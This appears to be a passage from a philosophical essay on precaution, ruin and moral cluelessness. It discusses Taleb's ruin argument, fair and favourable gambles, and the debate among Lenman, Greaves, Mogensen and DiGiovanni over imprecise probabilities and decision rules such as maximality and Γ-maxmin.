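The arguments so far concern single decisions. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, and four co-authors based a precautionary principle on repeated ones. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses "ruin" for an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left. A tiny risk of ruin, like the danger of crossing a road without looking, adds up with repetition until ruin is almost certain. Each risk may look acceptable as an exception, but the same reasoning would justify the next one. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

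The arithmetic is correct for a risk that stays constant. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the risk of ruin stays at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. But ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk continues and does not shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 82 percent. A risk that people take only once does not accumulate.

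Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite, because it lasts for all future time, while any gains are finite. Cost-benefit analysis then has no role, since any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every possible gain. This is hard to reconcile with their point that repeated risks accumulate. If humanity already faces a 0.1 percent risk every year from other causes, it can expect to last only about another 1,000 years. The expected loss from ruin today would then be about 1,000 years of human life, which is enormous but finite. The loss could be infinite only if people might reduce the other risks fast enough to survive forever. But then some gains could be infinite too, since wiping out a disease, for example, would prevent deaths in every later year.

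### A fair game that ends in ruin

Ruin can be certain even when expected value stays the same. Suppose a gambler starts with 10 coins and repeatedly bets one coin on a fair toss, stopping only if she reaches zero. She will go broke with probability 1. Yet because every toss is fair, her expected holding after any fixed number of tosses is still 10 coins.

| Tosses | Chance that she still has money | Average holding if she does | Average over all cases |
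|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 68% | 15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 125 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 1,250 | 10 |

As fewer gamblers survive, the survivors become richer by exactly enough to keep average wealth unchanged. Going broke prevents a gambler from making further bets, but those bets would have gained nothing on average. An absorbing state alone therefore does not give a gamble an asymmetric downside.

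If the bets are favourable, however, ruin lowers expected value. Suppose the gambler wins each toss with a probability of 60 percent, so that each bet gains her 0.2 coins on average. If she loses all 10 coins with 1,000 tosses left, she also loses the 200 coins she could have expected to win from those tosses. If the bets were unfavourable, going broke would save her from further expected losses.

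How bad human extinction would be therefore depends on what the future would otherwise have contained. People who expect later generations to live well, and perhaps better than their ancestors, have a strong reason to avoid small risks of ruin. Taking a risk repeatedly strengthens this reason only by raising the total probability of ruin. Anyone who expects the future to be bad on balance would draw the opposite conclusion, as the earlier discussion of astronomical suffering showed.

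The lesson of the fair game is open to two objections. First, the gambler's average of 10 comes from increasingly rare fortunes, and a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would refuse to play. Second, it matters when she gets value from her coins. If only her final holding counts and she never stops, she ends with nothing, but if she enjoys her coins as she goes along, her expected enjoyment stays the same at every toss. Human lives are more like coins enjoyed along the way, since extinction does not take away the value of lives already lived.

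### Choosing when every act could end in ruin

Taleb and colleagues say that the only strategy that matters against ruin is to ensure that no act can lead to it. This is impossible if every available act carries some risk of ruin. If ruin also counts as an infinite loss, all those acts have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses doesn't help choose between them. One could add a rule to choose the act least likely to cause ruin, but Taleb and colleagues want to avoid relying on such probabilities.

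A ban on risking ruin can also make ruin more likely. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of ruin each year, and an experiment with a one-off 0.1 percent risk of ruin would halve that yearly risk. The experiment would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 37 percent to 61 percent, so people who care only about survival should run it.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid paralysis by limiting their principle to systemic harm, which spreads through a connected system until it threatens everyone. They leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider a nuclear accident comparatively limited, but think genetically modified crops could spread around the world. They also treat many natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about lucky planets weakens this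 evidence.

The restriction excludes most everyday decisions, but people can still disagree about which dangers are systemic. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on modified crops because human design can spread one mistake everywhere, whereas natural changes usually stay local. Weitzman, who also worried about fat tails, was less concerned about these crops in 2009. He argued that nature has already tried countless mutations, so plants with genes selected for human purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He considered the climate much more dangerous because nothing comparable to today's greenhouse gas emissions seems to have happened before. Both sides agree that a global disaster would be terrible, but they disagree about how likely modified crops are to cause one, and calling the loss infinite does not resolve that disagreement.

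## Cluelessness: when there are reasons on both sides (2000 to 2026)

Biologists can study how dangerous modified crops are, which Taleb and Weitzman disagree about, but nobody can study most of the remote effects of an ordinary act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that this ignorance defeats consequentialism. If consequences make acts right or wrong, all of them count, including those centuries away. Almost any act changes who will later be born, so its unforeseeable effects will probably be far larger than its foreseeable ones. A consequentialist who rescues a drowning child therefore has no idea whether she has done the right thing, and Lenman thinks an ethical theory has to offer better guidance.

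In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a story about such a rescue. A priest named Max Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

### Lenman's four objections

The usual reply to Lenman is the expected-value form of the white-noise argument. Kühberger had no reason to think the boy was more likely to start a genocide than to prevent one, so the remote possibilities added nothing to the expected value of the rescue. The life he could save was reason enough to jump in. Lenman gives four objections to this reply, and the philosopher Richard Chappell has answered them in defence of expected value.

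Lenman's first objection is that the reply needs a rule for assigning equal probabilities, and that no such rule is sound. Chappell answers that the rescuer does not need one, because a story about a future Hitler counts against the rescue only if someone shows that the rescue makes him more likely, and nobody has. This answer puts the burden of proof on the critic, but it does not remove the need for a rule. Leaving the remote effects out of a sum has the same result as setting them to zero, and anyone who does that should have some reason to think zero is right. Chappell accepts that Greaves has a stronger answer, which supplies that reason.

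Lenman also thinks that one life gives a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act, because it is a drop in the ocean beside the unseen effects. Chappell seems right to reply that the strength of the reason depends on how much is at stake in that one life, however large the unseen effects are. In Norcross's story of the prisoners, the visitor's choice has an expected advantage of one life whether coin tosses decide the fate of two other prisoners or of seven million.

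The third objection is that an expected value of zero can reflect either knowledge that nothing will follow from an act or total ignorance of what will follow, and that treating the two alike is sophistry. Chappell agrees that they differ, but he thinks the difference should affect people's feelings and not their choice. Someone who knows that her act will have enormous effects of an unknown kind should be anxious and want more information. If she cannot get any, she should still save the child.

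Finally, Lenman suggests that some trivial acts may have few remote effects. A consequentialist's reasons for them would then be less diluted than her reasons for important acts, which is absurd. This follows only if unseen effects dilute reasons, which Chappell denies.

Lenman thinks people should not ordinarily treat unforeseeable consequences as a moral concern. Chappell objects with the example of a box from the gods. Opening it will either cause a future genocide or prevent one, and the owner has no clue which. The box gives her no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but she would be callous not to care what it did.

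### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to land heads or tails should put the chance of heads at one half. But the answer can depend on how people divide the possibilities. In an example from Greaves, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half. If the possibilities are the n possible colours, the chance is 1/n, but n depends on whether turquoise is a separate colour or a kind of blue, and nothing settles that.

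Quantities that vary continuously cause the same problem. Suppose a driver took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If all journey times in that range are equally likely, there is a one-half chance that she took more than 90 minutes, which would mean her average speed was below 40 miles an hour. But her average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and if all speeds in that range are equally likely, there is only a one-third chance that it was below 40.

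Many philosophers have concluded that people should abandon the principle. Greaves replies that the paradoxes refute only an unrestricted version of it. Doctors and statisticians often interpret medical evidence by starting from equal or "flat" probabilities, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing his doctor about a test result. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions, but she thinks some cases are clear without them, such as the moving hand, where every story about one act has an exact counterpart about the other.

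This matching also avoids the difficulty about the books. Someone can divide the stories about moving the hand as finely as she likes, but she can divide the stories about keeping it still in the same way, so the pairs remain. Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that people know even less about expected value than about actual results, because they would have to work out the expected value of each act separately. Greaves answers that they need only the difference in expected value between the acts.

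### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases of this kind simple cluelessness and thinks they pose no problem for anyone. She contrasts them with complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

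Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. Many of them donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Charity evaluators recommend it because the nets save young children's lives. But saving a child also adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and later that person's children. It may also lead parents to have fewer children, since they can expect more of them to survive. According to Mogensen, some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets them only partly.

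Even if researchers settled the effect on population, they would not know whether it was good. More people put more strain on wild species and natural resources. But larger populations have also produced more inventions, and if most lives are worth living, having more of them may be good in itself. The political scientist Emily Clough has raised a separate worry that foreign-funded health services may make governments less inclined to provide their own. Any of these effects could be larger than the benefit to the child.

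The principle of indifference cannot help here because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical. They rest on different facts and values. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires people to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Most of the unknowns that the young Tomasik left out of his calculation about seat belts were of this kind, so it was a mistake to assume that they cancelled out.

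### A sure gain that settles nothing

Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this mixed, a reasonable person will not have a single probability in mind. They describe her beliefs with a set of probability functions, one for each way of weighing the evidence that she cannot rule out. *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of someone who thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. She does not consider any figure in that range more likely than the others.

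Suppose an act has a remote effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000, while not acting is worth zero. The chance p of the good effect lies anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The expected value of the remote effect is

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000

which ranges from −100 to +100. Now suppose that the act also brings a sure gain.

| Chance of the good effect | Remote effect alone | With a sure gain of 10 | With a sure gain of 150 |
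|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −100 | −90 | +50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +10 | +150 |
| 0.55 | +100 | +110 | +250 |

If the good and bad effects balanced, the remote part would be worth exactly zero, and a sure gain of 10 would make the act better than doing nothing. With the range of probabilities, the act and the sure gain together are worth between −90 and +110, so the person choosing still cannot say whether the act is better than doing nothing. Only a sure gain of more than 100 would settle the choice. The act without the sure gain was therefore not equal in value to doing nothing, because even a small improvement to one of two equal options makes it better. A person who uses the white-noise argument here is claiming that p is exactly 0.5, when her evidence supports only a range from 0.45 to 0.55.

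She might try to get a single number by averaging over the range. If she gives equal weight to every probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the remote effect is worth zero on average. If she instead gives equal weight to all the corresponding odds, from 9 to 11 up to 11 to 9, it is worth about 6.7. If the act also brought a certain loss of 5, she would reject it under the first average and choose it under the second. This is the same problem as in the example of the driver's speed.

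### Mosquito nets and Batman

Mogensen combines ranges of this kind with the maximality rule. Under this rule, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value according to every probability function in the set. An act is permissible if no alternative is better. In the example with a sure gain of 10, both acting and not acting are permissible.

He applies the rule to a choice between two charities. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. In 2013 it arranged for a boy who had just finished treatment for leukaemia to spend a day in San Francisco pretending to fight crime beside an actor dressed as Batman. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists think it obvious that the money is better spent on the Against Malaria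 Foundation.

Mogensen agrees that saving a life is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but doubts that it is, because either gift will slightly change the chance of human extinction by affecting the size of the population, the state of the environment or the pace of invention. On a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom, lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, so a change of one in 10¹⁶ is worth as much as saving the child. Someone who prefers the nets because of the child must therefore be confident that they do not raise the risk of extinction by more than that, compared with the day as Batman. Mogensen thinks that at least one reasonable way of weighing the evidence would favour Make-A-Wish. If so, an impartial donor who follows the maximality rule need not prefer either charity.

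He admits that he cannot prove this. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a range of probabilities given evidence supports, so he relies on the intuition that the range is wide in this case. He also claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, which has odd results of its own. Suppose the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But each bet alone has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the rule lets a person decline the first and then the second.

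Greaves questions whether it is right to call both choices permissible. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two equally good meals. Sensible people would pick either meal without a second thought. If giving to either of two charities were simply permissible, donors should feel just as relaxed about choosing, and many do not. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no fact about whether either choice is permissible. But she also notes that complex cluelessness is everywhere, in decisions about going to war, choosing a degree or giving up caffeine, and that most people live with it quite well. So donors' unease may have some other cause.

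In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (Pablo Stafforini, 2019), an online discussion of the paper, a reader named Halstead objects that the paper's argument proves too much. Similar reasoning would make people clueless about their own interests, he says, yet he still would not walk into the road without looking. Max Daniel replies that people know much more about their own future welfare than about the good of the whole world. A life is short, and people can respond to what happens in it. Someone who comes to dislike her job can leave it, but someone who rescues a drowning boy can do nothing if the boy grows up to be a dictator. This answers the road example, and it also implies that cluelessness comes in degrees, which people have to judge case by case.

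### Consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list the effects that worry her. In a series of essays called *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the greater difficulty comes from the many possible effects that nobody has thought of, or that people have imagined only vaguely. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* criticises Mogensen for leaving out such unknown considerations, because the omission understates people's uncertainty and makes his argument easier for sceptics to resist.

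DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. First, a person can justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if she has reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she cannot say whether the ideal reasoner would give the first act a higher, lower or equal expected value. Third, everyone's understanding of the consequences across all of time and space is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's good does not by itself give any reason to prefer one act to another.

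Honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide people who are clueless about the total, and DiGiovanni excludes everyday aims from the conclusion. People can be sure that a sandwich will not kill them, because they understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the distant future, and past attempts to improve it are discouraging. A medieval European who wanted to benefit later centuries might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought of promoting science. More recently, campaigners have told people that farm animals are intelligent. If the audience replaces pork with many more chickens, the campaign may increase the suffering it was meant to reduce.

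DiGiovanni also does not think that a best guess with a wide margin of error is enough. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, the mark of an indeterminate belief is suspended judgement. Someone who has suspended judgement has no estimate, unlike someone with a wide margin of error, who can still act on a central estimate.

### Whether the unknown cancels out

The most direct reply repeats the white-noise argument. One critic imagines a woman with two hidden piles of heavy objects, who asks a person who knows nothing about either pile which one weighs more. The piles surely differ in weight, but it seems reasonable to say that on average he expects no difference. In the same way, people could expect the considerations they have not thought of to favour neither act.

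The piles are a case of simple cluelessness, because swapping "left" and "right" changes nothing. They would be a better model of a policy decision if he knew that the left pile came from a library and the right one from a kitchen, but had no idea how large either was. His reasons about the two piles would then not be symmetrical, and "level on average" would be much harder to defend.

The reply is more persuasive when it covers only considerations that nobody can describe. By definition, people have no particular reason to think that a wholly unknown consideration favours one act over another, so the acts seem symmetric in that respect. DiGiovanni would point to past discoveries that reversed earlier verdicts. But if new discoveries overturned verdicts exactly half the time, and the reversals were as large as the confirmations, the unknown would have an expected value of zero. The historical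 record is far too short and selective to support such an exact figure. Even if the unknown part cancels, the donor to the malaria charity still has to weigh the effects on population that she knows about.

Other critics deny that there is a clear line between the sandwich and the distant future. Skilled forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance without being able to list every mechanism involved, so people may have some ability to judge remote effects too. DiGiovanni replies that forecasters deal with familiar human behaviour and soon learn whether they were right. That is a good reason to trust their methods less for remote effects, but it does not show that the methods are worthless there.

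The argument drew wide attention in August 2026, when the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, devoted its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to it. PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026) advertised a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. According to Will Aldred's *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), the competition received 76 essays, and the three judges awarded smaller prizes but withheld the large one because none had significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni, so the verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

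One prize-winning essay shows that people can rule out some acts without knowing the probabilities. Suppose a remote effect is worth +1,000 or −1,000, with p between 0.45 and 0.55 as before. Act A brings the good result exactly when act B brings the bad one, and a third option is to pay 5 to avoid the decision. A is worse than paying for some values of p, and B is worse for others. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero whatever p is, which is better than −5, so paying is a mistake. One of the prize judges objected that this method helps little in choosing among the remaining acts, since an act that is best according to one probability function may be terrible according to another.

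Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the abruptness of the maximality rule. In the table's example, a sure gain of 99 leaves the two options unranked, while a gain of 101 makes acting definitely better. Vinding proposes comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead. In one version, the degree to which an act is preferable is the difference between the midpoints divided by half the combined width of the ranges. A sure gain of 10 makes acting preferable to degree 10/100, or 0.1, and a gain of 50 makes it preferable to degree 0.5.

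This matches the feeling that a larger sure gain is a stronger reason even when it does not settle the matter. But it relies on the ends of the range, which are vague. If the lower end of p is 0.40 instead of 0.45, the midpoint of the remote effect falls from 0 to −50, and an act with a sure gain of 10 goes from slightly preferable to clearly worse.

Another approach, which its supporters call bracketing, gives people a reason to ignore remote effects without claiming that those effects balance out. Under this approach, people should base their decisions on the consequences about which they are not clueless. A winning essay defends a version that considers people one at a time. The child under the net clearly benefits, and if nobody can tell whether the net is good or bad for any other particular person, the decision should rest on the child's interest. Aldred reports that one judge doubted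 this would work in practice, because the nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Supporters of bracketing also need to defend the idea that an effect matters less because nobody can tell whom it will help.

### What indeterminacy does to the case for caution

If remote effects are indeterminate, people cannot ignore them on the grounds that they balance. Refusing to act out of caution also needs as much justification as acting, because an act worth between −90 and +110 is worse than doing nothing on some ways of weighing the evidence and better on others.

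An asymmetric downside can still decide the matter if it is large enough compared with the uncertainty. Keep p between 0.45 and 0.55 and the good effect at 1,000, but let the bad effect be a loss of L. Without any sure gain, the highest expected value of the act is

0.55 × 1,000 − 0.45 × L

This is negative if L is more than about 1,222. So a loss only a quarter larger than the gain makes the act worse on every way of weighing the evidence, even if people don't agree on a single probability.

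For remote catastrophes the ranges are usually much wider. Suppose people can say only that an act's chance of causing a disaster and its chance of bringing a great benefit each lie between one in a billion and one in a million. The benefit could then be up to 1,000 times as likely as the disaster, so the loss must be more than 1,000 times as large as the gain before every pair of probabilities in this range favours caution. A loss twice as large as the gain would be enough to favour caution if the two were equally likely, but with this range some probabilities favour caution and others favour the act.

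A pessimistic decision rule seems to justify caution more directly. The rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maxmin, is to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example with a sure gain of 10, the lowest expected value of acting is −90 and doing nothing is worth zero, so the rule favours doing nothing.

That result depends on assuming that doing nothing has no uncertain effects. A government that bans a technology, or a donor who keeps her money, also changes the distant future. If doing nothing has remote effects worth between −100 and +100, its lowest value is −100, and the same rule favours the act with the sure gain. So the rule supports restraint only when the effects of acting are more uncertain than those of doing nothing, which is Sunstein's objection to precaution in another form. Mogensen objects more generally that rationality may permit such pessimism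 but surely does not require it. The rule can also lead people to pay to avoid free information.

Better information would help more than a pessimistic rule. If a study raised the lower end of p from 0.45 to 0.5, the act with the sure gain of 10 would be worth between 10 and 110, and people should go ahead. If it lowered the upper end to 0.49, the act would be worth between −90 and −10, and they should not. As with the dam, the chance of learning more can therefore be a reason to wait, even when the present evidence favours neither act. But DiGiovanni applies his argument to research too, because paying for a study and waiting for its results also have remote consequences.
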